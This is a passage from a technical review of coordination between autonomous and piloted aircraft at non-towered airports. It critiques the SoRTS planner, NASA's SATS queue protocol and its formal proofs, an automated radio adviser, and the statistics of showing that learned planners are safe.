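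The pilots could also choose at random, but this works poorly. With these numbers, random choice is stable only if each pilot continues about 2 percent of the time. Both would then yield in 96 percent of encounters, and both would continue in about one in 2,550. Each would lose almost two minutes on average, twice as much as by letting the other go first.

They would do much better with a signal that both can see. Suppose a coin toss decides who goes first. A pilot told to yield knows that the other will continue, so yielding costs one minute and disobeying costs 100. A pilot told to continue loses nothing by obeying and two minutes by yielding. Both therefore follow the coin, and each loses half a minute on average. Im (2026), in *Noncooperative Coordination for Decentralized Air Traffic Management*, gives the general definition of such an arrangement, called a correlated equilibrium. In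 terms of minutes lost, it requires that for every pilot, every instruction a and every alternative a′:

Σ z(a, b) × [c(a′, b) − c(a, b)] ≥ 0

Here b is what the other pilot does, z is the probability of each pair of actions, c is the minutes lost, and the sum covers every b. For a pilot assigned to yield by the coin toss, the sum is 0.5 × (100 − 1) = 49.5. For one assigned to continue, it is 0.5 × (2 − 0) = 1. Both sums are positive, so neither pilot gains by disobeying.

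At a non-towered airport, custom, right-of-way rules and radio calls can all settle which aircraft goes first. By custom, a pilot follows the airplane ahead in the pattern. The right-of-way rules also set an order, but if two pilots disagree about whether one of them is on final, both may continue.

A radio call resolves this by committing the speaker. Once A's pilot announces that A will extend the downwind leg and follow B, continuing is clearly B's best choice. If B's pilot misses that call, the worst result in the table is that each aircraft loses two minutes, but if B's pilot misses a call that A is turning onto base, both may continue. An autonomous aircraft that is unsure whether others can hear it should therefore yield by default.

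Courtesy alone doesn't settle who goes first, because even if both pilots cared only about the total delay, either order would cause the same one-minute delay. Courtesy helps more when many small adjustments add up. Im describes simulations with 24 hours of European flight data in which the managers of crowded airspace sectors shifted departure times. Each manager tried to reduce their own sector's overload plus a fraction κ of the other sectors' overload, and even a very small κ reduced the total overload substantially.

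### Forecasts that leave out the planner's own effect

Many planners first forecast what others will do and then find a path around the forecast. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) shows how this can go wrong when a robot and a pedestrian approach a door from opposite sides. The door is wide enough for both, but the robot forecasts that the pedestrian will walk straight through and leave no room. It therefore dodges, although the pedestrian would probably have moved over a little.

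In a crowd, a robot can stop entirely if its planner ignores how people will react to it. Researchers call this the freezing robot problem, in which "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe." *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) reports 488 runs with a real robot among pedestrians. A planner that didn't account for people's cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that did.

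A traffic pattern doesn't have to be very busy to cause this problem. Suppose five airplanes are practicing landings, evenly spaced on circuits of five and a half minutes. One passes any given point every 66 seconds. If an uncrewed Caravan is to stay a minute from the airplanes ahead and behind, it needs a two-minute gap. A planner that assumes nobody will adjust won't find one until an airplane leaves. A human pilot would make a radio call and join anyway, and the pilots behind would extend their downwind legs.

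*Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023) describes the equivalent for an automated car joining a busy road. If the planner assumes that an oncoming driver will hold a constant speed, the car waits, and in dense traffic it could wait indefinitely, but if the planner predicts that the driver will slow down, the car goes first. The planner limits how hard it assumes the other driver will brake. This limit would matter even more in the air, because a business jet may be unable to slow down enough to follow A.

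A planner that relies too heavily on others reacting to it will cut in front of them. *Contingencies from Observations* (2021) warns that a planner becomes overconfident if it assumes it controls everyone, and *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) reports that cars using game theory to influence people were starting to drive more aggressively. If two such planners met, each might continue because it expected the other to yield.

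A planner that uses no game theory can also cut in front of another airplane. Suppose pilots in the recordings usually made room when an airplane turned base ahead of them. A network trained on those recordings may forecast that B will make room too. But the earlier pilots made room because they had seen the other airplane or heard its call. If B's pilot has done neither, turning base could be dangerous.

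It helps to plan for more than one reaction. A has 40 seconds left on the downwind leg, so its planner doesn't have to predict yet whether B will yield. It can prepare to turn base if B slows and to extend the downwind leg if B doesn't, while announcing A's position so that B's pilot can respond. *Contingencies from Observations* calls this planning "active contingency" when it accounts for both the robot's effect on others and their effect on the robot.

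### How SoRTS searches

Navarro, Patrikar and colleagues (2023), in *SoRTS*, applied these ideas to non-towered airports. SoRTS, short for Social Robot Tree Search, uses Monte Carlo tree search, like the planner in the previous section, but also simulates another aircraft's moves. Three components guide the search:

- The social module predicts each aircraft's next moves from the recent tracks of all of them. It uses Social-PatteRNN, the forecasting network described earlier, trained on the TrajAir recordings from Butler.
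- The reference module compares each move with a path that follows FAA guidance, taken from a library built from the same recordings.
- The cost map again favors places where recorded aircraft often flew, with a separate map for each wind direction.

The search gives a move a from position s this score:

U(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c₁ × P_S(s,a) + c₂ × P_R(s,a)

P_S(s,a) = p_S(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q and N mean the same as in the earlier planner's score. P_R is the average value from the reference module, and p_S is the probability the social module assigns to the move. The p_S term shrinks as the search tries a move more often, while the P_R term does not. Navarro and colleagues set c₁ to 2 and c₂ to 5. After 16 visits to a position and seven tries of a move, the score is Q + p_S + 5 × P_R, so the reference path has five times the weight of the social forecast.

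The program simulates the aircraft in turn, trying a move for its own aircraft, then one for the other, and so on. It discards any move that would bring them closer than a minimum distance. In an example with two aircraft merging onto one path, this removes the futures in which they collide but leaves both cutting in and yielding as options. The social module makes the search favor yielding. The aircraft then makes the move that the search tried most often.

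The pseudocode in *Learned Tree Search for Long-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Shared Airspace*, an earlier version of the paper, shows that the program chooses the other aircraft's simulated moves with the same score it uses for its own. SoRTS can therefore account for another pilot's reactions, which a fixed forecast cannot. But it assumes the pilot weighs safety, custom and the standard pattern as SoRTS does. A pilot who is in a hurry or hasn't seen the aircraft may choose differently.

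The final paper prints its safety condition the wrong way round. It requires the distance between two aircraft to be less than d, which would force them to stay too close. The correct condition, which appears in the earlier version, is:

‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖ ≥ d

Discarding simulated conflicts doesn't guarantee that the real aircraft will stay that far apart. SoRTS chooses among 252 moves, each lasting 20 seconds, so two aircraft have 63,504 possible pairs of first moves. The search expands its tree only 50 times before each decision, so it depends heavily on its three components to suggest the right moves.

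### Only the nearest aircraft

When there are more than two aircraft, SoRTS saves time by simulating only its own and the nearest other one. The social module still takes every aircraft's track into account, but the search doesn't check its moves for conflicts with the others.

The nearest aircraft may not be the most dangerous. Suppose airplane C is half a nautical mile behind A on the downwind leg. When A reaches the point where it would turn base, B is still about 2.9 miles away, so a search from A's position would include C but not B. If A and C both continue around the pattern, C is still nearer when A turns onto final, but B is 1.2 miles behind A and closing at 50 knots.

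Checking each of the other aircraft separately isn't enough. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) explain in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* that an aircraft may be able to avoid either of two others but not both. For example, it might escape one only by turning left and the other only by turning right. Researchers call such a position a "leaky corner," and finding all of them in advance is still an open problem.

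Choi and colleagues train a policy to keep an aircraft out of places where it could conflict with several others at once. If the aircraft enters one anyway, a separate program picks the pair that most urgently needs to act, which isn't necessarily the nearest pair, and corrects the aircraft's path. In tests with small drones and simulated air taxis, this reduced conflicts without making trips much longer. They also point out that systems such as TCAS and ACAS X assume that each conflict involves no more than two aircraft, because earlier planning usually keeps the others away. At a non-towered airport, nobody does that planning for visual traffic.

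### Twenty-six pilots in a simulator

Navarro and colleagues asked 26 FAA-certified pilots to share a simulated airport with SoRTS. Fourteen had private licenses, eight had commercial ones, three were students and one was an airline pilot. They averaged 986 flight hours. Each pilot made three landings while a second aircraft tried to land on the same runway. A human, SoRTS and a simpler planner each flew the second aircraft once, in random order. The simpler planner used the same social and reference modules as SoRTS but chose the best next move without looking further ahead.

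After each landing, the pilots rated the second aircraft on a five-point scale. The researchers then compared the average ratings and counted a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.05.

| Comparison | Efficiency rating | Safety rating | Time spent too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoRTS and human | p = 0.682 | p = 0.322 | p = 0.237 |
| SoRTS and simpler planner | p = 0.009 | p = 0.022 | p = 0.694 |
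| Human and simpler planner | p = 0.009 | p = 0.016 | p = 0.199 |

(The paper gives 0.322 as both the p-value and the test statistic for the safety ratings of SoRTS and the human. That statistic would give a p-value of about 0.75, so one of the two figures is probably a copying error. Neither would be significant.)

The pilots clearly preferred SoRTS to the simpler planner. Their ratings of SoRTS and the human didn't differ significantly, but this doesn't show that the two were equally good. If the difference between a pilot's two ratings typically varied by about one point, a test with 26 pilots would miss a true average difference of half a point about three times in ten. To show that SoRTS was as good as a human, the researchers would have had to choose the largest difference they could accept and show that the true difference was smaller.

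The safety rating is also a weak measure of collision risk, because it leaves out the pilots' ratings of that risk. The researchers averaged only the scores for comfort and predictability, because these correlated most strongly with how far pilots trusted the second aircraft. Both matter in a traffic pattern, but an aircraft can fly smoothly and predictably and still come into conflict with another.

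The measured distances don't show an advantage for SoRTS either. The researchers write that the simpler planner came too close more often than SoRTS or the human, but no two of the three differed significantly. There were also too few flights to judge how often a rare event happens. An aircraft that came too close on 11 percent of flights would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 26 flights without coming too close. The threshold for "too close" is also uncertain, because the paper's earlier version used 0.5 km and the final one 0.3 km, yet both report identical statistics.

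The human followed the reference path significantly more closely than SoRTS did. But SoRTS handled at least one encounter with a pilot who ignored the standard pattern. It landed normally, while the simpler planner crossed the runway twice.

*Learned Tree Search for Long-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Shared Airspace* reports that the pilots also guessed whether the second pilot was human. Eighteen of the 26 said yes for SoRTS, compared with 12 for the actual human and 12 for the simpler planner. If the pilots had tossed coins, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would happen about 8 percent of the time. Their answers were only weakly related to how much they trusted the other aircraft.

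### SoRTS among copies of itself

To test more situations, Navarro and colleagues ran simulations in which every aircraft used SoRTS. The aircraft started about 10 km from the airport and all had to land on the same runway. The team did 100 runs for each number of aircraft, and ran the same tests with the simpler planner. An aircraft failed if it came within 0.2 km of another, strayed from its route or took too long.

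| Aircraft | SoRTS landed | SoRTS too close | Simpler planner landed | Simpler planner too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.5% | 4.0% | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 86.3% | 12.7% | 74.7% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 86.0% | 13.0% | 74.0% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 16.4% | 69.4% | 21.2% |

SoRTS did better at every number of aircraft tested, which suggests that looking ahead helps. But these failure rates are far too high for real flights. The 0.2 km limit is about 660 feet, less than half the 1,500 feet in the detect-and-avoid standard for the terminal area. With five aircraft, 16.4 percent is 82 of 500 aircraft. Since every such failure involves at least two aircraft, these failures occurred in between 17 and 41 of the 100 runs. The runs were harder than ordinary traffic because all the aircraft started at the same distance and height and headed for one runway.

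The failures probably increased partly because each aircraft had more others to avoid. Going from two aircraft to five raises the number of others from one to four, and the share that came too close also rose about fourfold. But that share tripled between two aircraft and three, when the number of others only doubled. With three aircraft, SoRTS also starts to simulate only the nearest aircraft. The simpler planner, which doesn't use this shortcut, got only one and a half times worse between two aircraft and three. The shortcut may therefore have caused some of the failures, but confirming this would require a test that simulated every aircraft.

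The earlier version used a limit of 0.5 km and reported different results. SoRTS succeeded in 96.5 percent of cases with two aircraft and 71.0 percent with four. With two aircraft, they came too close in 2.0 percent of cases, half the rate in the final paper. The larger limit should have produced more failures, so something else about the tests must also have changed.

### Knowing what everyone wants

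SoRTS assumes perfect knowledge of where every aircraft is and where it is going. In the tests, this was easy because all the aircraft were landing on the same runway.

A real aircraft would have to work out other pilots' intentions from their tracks and radio calls. Vinodh Sangeetha and colleagues built a system that labeled 83 percent of calls correctly. If its errors were independent, it would correctly identify the intentions of all three pilots in a group of three only about 57 percent of the time, even if each had made a call.

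An error about another aircraft's intentions can make the whole search unreliable. If SoRTS wrongly predicts that B is leaving, B never lands in its simulations, so the search may not rule out any moves that conflict with B's landing. A safer planner would simulate several possible goals for B and weight them by probability, but this would divide its 50 searches among more futures. Navarro and colleagues list better handling of uncertainty as future work.

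### The same planner in every aircraft

If a freight company sends several aircraft to the same airport, they will probably all run the same planner. Each could then predict the others well, but they might also all make the same choice at the same time. *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation* (Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno, 2025) studies robots that share one policy and don't tell each other their plans. When two of them meet in a symmetrical position, each may give way to the other, so neither gets past.

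*How Shall I Drive?* (2019) found a similar problem in simulated meetings between a car and a human driver. It compared three strategies: reacting to the other driver, acting first, and a socially aware mixture of the two. The published measure of how gracefully the car behaved (lower is better) was infinite whenever the car and an unaggressive driver used the same strategy.

Ground robots can stop while they work out who goes first, but fixed-wing aircraft can't. Two aircraft that both go around may meet again one circuit later, having used fuel and delayed everyone else. If both then abandon the go-around and continue the approach, the result is worse. Any real difference between them, such as height, speed or distance from the runway, would help as long as both measure and interpret it the same way.

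Nakao and colleagues trained their robots to break the symmetry by choosing which side to pass on. They describe the choice with a winding number, which adds up how far the direction from one robot to the other turns as they pass:

w = (Δθ₁ + Δθ₂ + … + Δθₙ) / 2π

Each Δθ is the change in direction during one time step. If two robots pass in opposite directions, the total is close to half a turn, so w is about 0.5 or −0.5 depending on the side. A learned planner chooses a target for w, and a conventional controller steers to meet it. The robots update their plans at different random times so they don't all change course together. The method reduced deadlocks and collisions in simulation and with small tabletop robots, but the planner had to be trained separately for each number of robots. At an airport, aircraft would have to choose what order to go in as well as which side to pass on.

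Robots can also develop a convention that nobody gave them. *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms* (2026) describes four-legged robots that learned to keep right when they met on a narrow bridge, although nothing in their training rewarded it. Such a convention could help identical aircraft coordinate, but they would share the traffic pattern with pilots who had never learned it. If the aircraft learned to settle conflicts by turning right, they would break the law in a left-hand pattern and surprise everyone else.

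In *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors*, Aloor and Balakrishnan (2026) trained simulated fixed-wing aircraft to fly through narrow corridors without a controller. All the aircraft used the same policy, which was trained with groups of three aircraft, and each chose its own turns and speed from local information. Their reward depended on reaching the goal, passing through the corridor in the right order and staying at least 0.3 km apart. The table shows the share of time in the corridors that aircraft spent less than 0.3 km apart.

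| Route | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft | 10 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corridor | 1% | 8% | 14% |
| Two corridors in a row | 1% | 6% | 17% |
| One corridor that splits | 2% | 7% | 12% |

None of the aircraft collided, and they stayed inside the corridors at least 94 percent of the time. The policy therefore learned to line the aircraft up without anyone assigning places. But it kept aircraft apart much less reliably in larger groups. Aloor and Balakrishnan tested the larger groups in the same space, so the results don't show how much of the decline came from crowding and how much from training with only three aircraft. The simulation also had no vertical dimension and no aircraft flown by people. Aloor and Balakrishnan expect a separate system to step in when two aircraft get too close in the crowded cases.

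### Agreeing by talking or trading

Planners can avoid some of these problems by communicating. In *GameChat* (2025), robots talk to each other in ordinary language to decide which has the more urgent task and should go first. The paper points out that a fixed convention, such as keeping right, works only if robots follow it even when it isn't in their interest. At an airport, a conversation could let an aircraft short of fuel go ahead of one practicing landings, but it would also occupy the radio channel that everyone else needs.

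Im and colleagues propose a trading auction instead of a conversation. A coordinator first calculates the safe landing orders, and the aircraft then bid for the ones they prefer. On its turn, each aircraft chooses the order that is best for it, counting the payments promised so far. If there are four aircraft, the bidder promises to pay four units of something valuable, such as carbon credits, if that order wins. Each aircraft, including the bidder, would then receive one unit. This makes the order less attractive to the bidder and more attractive to the others. When the bidding starts to repeat itself, the payments get smaller. The auction ends when each aircraft finds the remaining orders almost equally good.

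In 1,000 simulations with four aircraft and 24 possible orders, the auction always ended, after a median of 53 steps and a maximum of 380. At one ADS-B message per second, that is typically 53 seconds and at most six minutes and 20 seconds. Im and colleagues consider this fast enough for operations. It might be for aircraft still far from the airport, but airplane A is only 136 seconds from the runway and should turn base before even a typical auction would end.

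Stopping the auction early saves time but gives worse results. When the researchers stopped it at the fifth step and chose the most popular order so far, the median total cost rose from the lowest possible to almost three times that. Every aircraft in the pattern, including antique airplanes with no electrical system, would also need equipment to send and receive bids.

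## Replacing the missing controller with a protocol or a machine

The planners described so far have to work out for themselves which aircraft should go first. A system on the ground could instead set the order for all of them. If the pilots of aircraft A and B are both told that B lands first, neither has to guess what the other will do. In the early 2000s, NASA designed such a system for airports with no tower or radar coverage, as part of its Small Aircraft Transportation System (SATS) program. It was meant to replace the "one in, one out" rule in bad weather.

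### A queue with four places

*Small Aircraft Transportation System, Higher Volume Operations Concept* (Abbott, Jones and colleagues, 2004) sets out rules for a "self-controlled area" around the airport in instrument weather. The area is about 10 nautical miles in radius and 3,000 feet high, and controllers separate IFR flights only outside it. A computer at the airport, called the airport management module, tracks the aircraft by ADS-B and gives each arrival a place in the queue. Pilots inside the area keep their own distance from the aircraft ahead, but they may not choose the order.

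Arrivals enter at one of two points, one on each side of the approach path. Each point has two levels, 2,000 and 3,000 feet above the airport, where aircraft can circle while they wait. A normal arrival goes like this:

1. A few minutes before reaching its entry point, the aircraft requests a place over a data link. If the area is full, the module replies "standby," and the aircraft waits above the area under a controller.
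2. When a place opens, the module tells the pilot which aircraft to follow and where to go if the landing fails. The pilot checks on a cockpit display that the level below is free, then asks the controller for permission to descend.
3. The pilot descends to the lowest free level at the entry point.
4. Once the aircraft ahead is far enough along, the pilot starts the approach. In the simplest version, a chart gives a fixed distance, such as when the leader is six miles from the runway.
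5. A pilot who can't land flies a missed approach, climbing away to the lowest free level at the assigned point. The module then gives the aircraft a new place in the queue.

The queue holds at most four aircraft because each one may need somewhere to wait if it misses its approach. No controller is available to improvise, so the module reserves one of the four waiting levels for each arrival before letting it in. It also sends consecutive aircraft to opposite points so that a fast aircraft can't catch up with a slow one if both fail to land. Departing pilots find their own gap between arrivals and get a release from the distant controller.

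Abbott and colleagues compare the module to a "simple counter" rather than an automated controller. Thompson and Bussolari (2001) proposed a more ambitious ground system for SATS that would also separate aircraft in the air and on the ground.

### Proving that the queue works

Because the rules are simple, researchers could check them mathematically. *Formal Analysis of the Operational Concept for the Small Aircraft Transportation System* (Muñoz, Carreño and Dowek, 2006) compares the protocol to a board game. The board has 12 zones, such as a waiting level or a part of the approach, and the aircraft are pieces that move between zones under 15 rules. A computer starts with an empty board and tries every permitted move, then every move from each resulting position, until it finds no new positions. *Safety Verification of the Small Aircraft Transportation System Concept of Operations* (Carreño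 and Muñoz) reports 54,280 positions with departures included.

This search showed that there are never more than four arriving aircraft, or more than one at any waiting level. An aircraft that misses its approach always has a free level at its assigned point. Aircraft land in order, and every aircraft eventually lands or leaves.

Finally, Carreño and Muñoz showed that the module's rules never lead to a deadlock in which an aircraft waiting at 2,000 feet must follow one waiting directly above it at 3,000 feet. The lower aircraft couldn't start its approach until the upper one had, and the upper one couldn't descend because the lower one was in the way.

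The board has no distances, so it can't show how far apart two aircraft on the same approach are. Muñoz and colleagues therefore added the length of each segment and a range of permitted speeds. If both entry points are the same distance from the runway, the smallest possible gap during the approach is:

G = S − (L − S) × (v_max − v_min) / v_min

Here S is the gap when the second aircraft starts the approach, L is the length of the approach, and v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest permitted speeds. In the paper's example, L is 15 nautical miles, S is 6 and speeds range from 90 to 120 knots. The first aircraft then has nine miles left, which takes six minutes at 90 knots. In that time the second covers 12 miles at 120 knots, so the gap shrinks from six miles to three. The computer had to prove 117 statements to cover every case, including missed approaches, where the minimum gap is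 about 4.7 miles.

The guarantee depends heavily on the speed limits. If the follower flew at 180 knots, as the Cessna 340 did at Watsonville, the formula would give a gap of minus three miles, meaning the follower could overtake the leader. Waiting until the leader is six miles from the runway, as in NASA's simple chart rule, increases S from six miles to nine. The minimum gap would then be three miles even with the follower at 180 knots, and seven miles at 120 knots.

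Shinya Umeno and Nancy Lynch at MIT used a different method to prove that the protocol's safety limits always hold. In *Proving Safety Properties of an Aircraft Landing Protocol using Timed/untimed I/O Automata* (2006), they proved that the limits hold at the start and that no permitted move can break them. A proof-checking program verified each step. In *Safety Verification of an Aircraft Landing Protocol* (2007), they built a model with continuous movement, showed that the earlier results carry over to it, and proved minimum distances between aircraft.

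All these proofs assume that pilots follow the procedures. Muñoz and colleagues write that the safety properties generally fail if they don't. For instance, a pilot who flies to the wrong point after a missed approach may find no free level there. The proofs also assume that the model matches the real procedures. To support this assumption, the researchers had NASA's designers review the model.

Muñoz and colleagues extended the model to cover some failures. If the module stops working, the area closes to new arrivals, and any aircraft already inside that misses its approach still has somewhere to wait. The area also closes if an aircraft loses its voice radio or stops exchanging position data. The analysis found nine problems in the original concept, including one major flaw, and NASA accepted all ten resulting recommendations.

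### Trials with pilots and controllers

*SATS HVO Concept Validation Experiment*, by Consiglio, Williams and colleagues, describes a simulator test with 15 pilots at NASA's Langley Research Center. Twelve of them then flew the procedures in a Cirrus SR22, a single-engine airplane, according to *The Small Aircraft Transportation System Higher Volume Operations (SATS HVO) Flight Experiment*, by Williams, Murdoch and Adams. All were qualified to fly on instruments but had fewer than 1,000 flight hours. The other traffic existed only on their displays.

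When two other aircraft were ahead of them, pilots using the new procedures landed in about half the time they needed under "one in, one out". They also held their speed slightly better, with a typical error of 4.8 knots instead of 5.8. All 12 preferred the new procedures to the old ones, which had kept them circling for more than 30 minutes. The flights included missed approaches but no conflicts or failures, so they showed that pilots could follow the rules but didn't test what would happen if someone broke them. In June 2005, six aircraft flew the procedures in a public demonstration at Danville, Virginia.

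*Air Traffic Control Studies of Small Aircraft Transportation System Operations* (Greco, Magyarits and Doucett) describes three FAA simulations of the concept from the controllers' side. Professional controllers handed over arrivals faster than under existing procedures and generally had less work.

In NASA's computer simulations, delays began to grow out of control at 8 takeoffs and landings an hour under one in, one out, and at 24 an hour under the new procedures. Half of those 24 were arrivals, which fits the chart rule that each aircraft starts once the one ahead has flown nine miles. At 90 to 120 knots, this rule allows 10 to 13 arrivals an hour. FLYING Magazine gives 15 to 20 approaches an hour, which would mean starting when the one ahead has flown only six miles.

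NASA had hoped that airports could use the system by 2010, but the program ended in 2005 with several questions still open, including who would switch the area on and off and how the module would identify the runway in use. Airports still follow the one in, one out practice.

### An automatic adviser on the radio

NASA's queue was for specially equipped aircraft in instrument weather. *Autonomous Air Traffic Control for Non-Towered Airports* (Mahboubi and Kochenderfer, 2015) proposed a system for the ordinary traffic pattern that would track aircraft from the ground and advise pilots over the CTAF. The advice could include which leg to fly next, but the pilot would remain responsible for avoiding other aircraft.

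The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to plan when the results of actions are uncertain. It divides the airport and its pattern into 27 locations, so four aircraft can be arranged in 27⁴, or about 531,000, ways. At each step, the system either advises one aircraft where to go next or gives no advice. A pilot who receives advice follows it with probability α, the cooperation factor. Airborne pilots who receive none choose at random among the available next locations.

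A collision costs 1,000 points, and each aircraft waiting on the ground costs 10, so that the system doesn't simply keep everyone there. Each radio call also has a cost, which the researchers varied. The computer finds the best policy by repeatedly updating the value U of every arrangement s:

U(s) = maxₐ [R(s,a) + 0.95 × Σ T(s′|s,a) U(s′)]

R is the immediate reward for action a, with penalties counted as negative rewards. T is the probability that the next arrangement will be s′, and the sum covers every possible s′. The factor 0.95 makes later penalties count slightly less. The whole calculation took six minutes on one processor core.

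Suppose an airplane can fly either of two legs next, and another aircraft is about to occupy one of them. If a radio call carries a penalty of 100 points, the expected penalties are as follows, ignoring the small discount for later penalties.

| Chance that the pilot follows advice | Cost of silence | Cost of the better call |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 150 |
| 50% | 500 | 600 |
| 0% | 500 | 100 |

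A call is worthwhile if the pilot usually complies, but it achieves nothing if the pilot follows advice only half the time. The last row is a quirk of the model. If a pilot always does the opposite, the system can prevent a collision by recommending the dangerous leg. Mahboubi and Kochenderfer found this behavior in their results and note that it would be undesirable in practice.

A more realistic simulation then tested the policies with four aircraft flying at different speeds and a cooperation factor of 0.95. Each of 1,000 runs lasted until two aircraft nearly collided or 20 hours had passed. Without advice, all 1,000 runs ended in a near collision. With advice, about 900 did when the penalty for a call was half the penalty for a collision. The advice also delayed the near collisions. The system made roughly one call a minute, which would occupy the CTAF about 8 percent of the time if each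 call lasted five seconds.

When calls carried almost no penalty, however, the system did worse than making no calls at all, although the same policy had done well in the simpler model. It sent more waiting aircraft onto the runway, based on the assumption that it could keep them apart, but the aircraft no longer moved in the neat steps that the simpler model assumed.

These near-collision rates are far higher than in real life because the simulated pilots never look out for each other, so the comparison doesn't show how much the advice would add to what pilots already do. The model also has no instruction to separate two aircraft turning toward each other from left and right base, and it assumes that the system has every aircraft's exact position. A later Stanford thesis, *Automated air traffic control for non-towered airports*, allows for uncertain positions and uses radar data to learn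 how pilots fly the pattern. Darrell and colleagues, who use language models to look for hazards in CTAF calls, also see automated control as a possible safety layer at these airports.

### Remote towers and shared flight plans

A remote tower keeps a human controller with full authority, who watches the airport through cameras from another building. Someone still has to pay for the cameras and the staff. Örnsköldsvik in Sweden began using a remote tower in 2015, and London City Airport switched to one in 2021. In the United States, the FAA ended a trial at Leesburg, Virginia, in 2023.

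Drone operators are trying another approach, sharing their flight plans before takeoff. Each plan reserves blocks of airspace for certain times, and if two plans overlap, one operator changes theirs. In 2024 the FAA allowed two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to share airspace near Dallas this way. *NASA UTM Architecture Targets Drones and Advanced Air Mobility* (AirPro News, 2026) reports that NASA is extending its drone traffic system to emergency response, federal security and advanced air mobility, which includes air taxis. Shared plans could stop two freight companies from sending aircraft to the same small airport at the same minute, but they wouldn't help with a student pilot who is practicing landings and hasn't filed a plan.

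### Equipment, authority and the airplane without a radio

NASA's protocol requires ADS-B, a data link and a traffic display in every participating aircraft. Mahboubi and Kochenderfer avoid most of this expense by requiring only a radio, but their suggested ground sensors detect aircraft by their transponder replies, so they would miss an antique airplane with no electrical system.

Abbott and colleagues have a procedure for IFR aircraft that lack the equipment. The controller tells the module to stop accepting arrivals, waits for the area to empty, and then clears the unequipped aircraft to use the airport alone. This is safe but slow. If four aircraft are in the queue and the first is just starting its approach, the chart rule implies a wait of 21 to 28 minutes, even with no missed approaches. A few unequipped aircraft an hour would return the airport to one-in, one-out operation.

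The protocol largely avoids the problem of VFR traffic because the area exists only in weather that keeps most VFR pilots on the ground. The proofs therefore don't apply on clear days, when an uncrewed Caravan might meet an airplane that has never contacted the module.

An automatic adviser would work on clear days but would have no authority. If it told a pilot on final to let another aircraft land first, § 91.113(g) would still give the pilot on final the right of way. The advice could settle the landing order, like the coin toss in the earlier example, if pilots expected each other to follow it. We don't know whether they would, because Mahboubi and Kochenderfer chose the 95 percent cooperation rate and didn't test the system with real pilots. NASA's protocol has a firmer basis, because an aircraft needs a controller's clearance to enter the area.

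Neither design fully handles aircraft without radios. In Mahboubi and Kochenderfer's model, a pilot who can't hear advice and has two possible legs would choose between them at random. This is equivalent to a cooperation factor of 0.5, at which advising that pilot has no effect. The system could direct the other aircraft out of the way instead, but the published model gives every pilot the same cooperation factor, so it can't treat the pilot without a radio differently.

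Even in NASA's queue, where every aircraft has the equipment, Abbott and colleagues wanted a separate system to detect conflicts as a backup.

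## Why a learned planner is hard to assure

Before an uncrewed Caravan can carry freight to a small airport, someone has to show that it is safe enough. Engineers call the evidence "assurance". They state in advance what the system must do and what would count as proof, then collect that proof. This works well for a system like ACAS X, which looks up its advice in a fixed table. Planners like SoRTS are harder to assure because they learned from recordings, examine only a few of the available moves, and fly among people who react to them.

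### Three million hours without an accident

The most direct evidence comes from flying the aircraft and counting its accidents. If accidents happen at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of having none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below λ, T has to be long enough that an aircraft with that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of avoiding an accident:

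e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives T ≈ 3/λ

Showing a rate below one accident per million hours therefore takes about 3 million hours without an accident. One aircraft flying 2,000 hours a year would need 1,500 years. A single accident raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

| Rate to be shown | Accident-free hours needed | Time for a fleet of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 1.5 years |
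| One per million hours | 3 million | 15 years |
| One per 4 million hours (midair collisions in general aviation) | 12 million | 60 years |
| One per 650 million hours (midair collisions of jets) | 1.95 billion | 9,750 years |

The rate for jets comes from Katz and colleagues, who also report that the world's jets fly about 75 million hours a year. Even with data from that whole fleet, it would take 26 years to demonstrate the safety of jets this way.

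For separate trials, the equivalent formula is (1 − ε)^N = 0.05, where ε is the failure rate and N is the number of trials without a failure. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on supervising AI software agents, calculates that ten trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 25.9 percent. Twenty-six trials, the number of pilots who flew with SoRTS, could not rule out a rate of about 11 percent, even if every flight had been free of failures.

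Counting test hours can also overstate the evidence that a planner is safe. If an hour's flight includes ten minutes near other traffic at the destination, only a sixth of the time tests how the planner handles a traffic pattern. The formula assumes independent trials, but a thousand landings among the same dozen local pilots are not independent. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* distinguishes the failure rate under supervision from the rate without it. If a safety pilot takes over before a conflict develops, the flight should count against the planner even though it ends without an accident.

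Counting near misses instead of collisions would take less time. If one near midair collision in 40 ends in a collision, as in the earlier estimate for ordinary airplanes, a limit of one collision per million hours corresponds to 40 near misses per million hours. Showing that near misses are rarer than that takes about 75,000 hours, or 38 aircraft-years. But if an uncrewed aircraft mostly has near misses with airplanes it failed to detect, a larger share of them might end in collisions, and its records might not include them all. For doubtful records, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends calculating the confidence under each possible version of events and using the lowest.

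### Correcting faults and starting small

The statistical problem is much older than learned planners. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

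They also examined a more hopeful approach, which is to correct each fault as it appears and extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over six corrections. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to meet the target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolation is even less reliable for a learned planner, because retraining a network to correct one mistake can change what it does in other situations.

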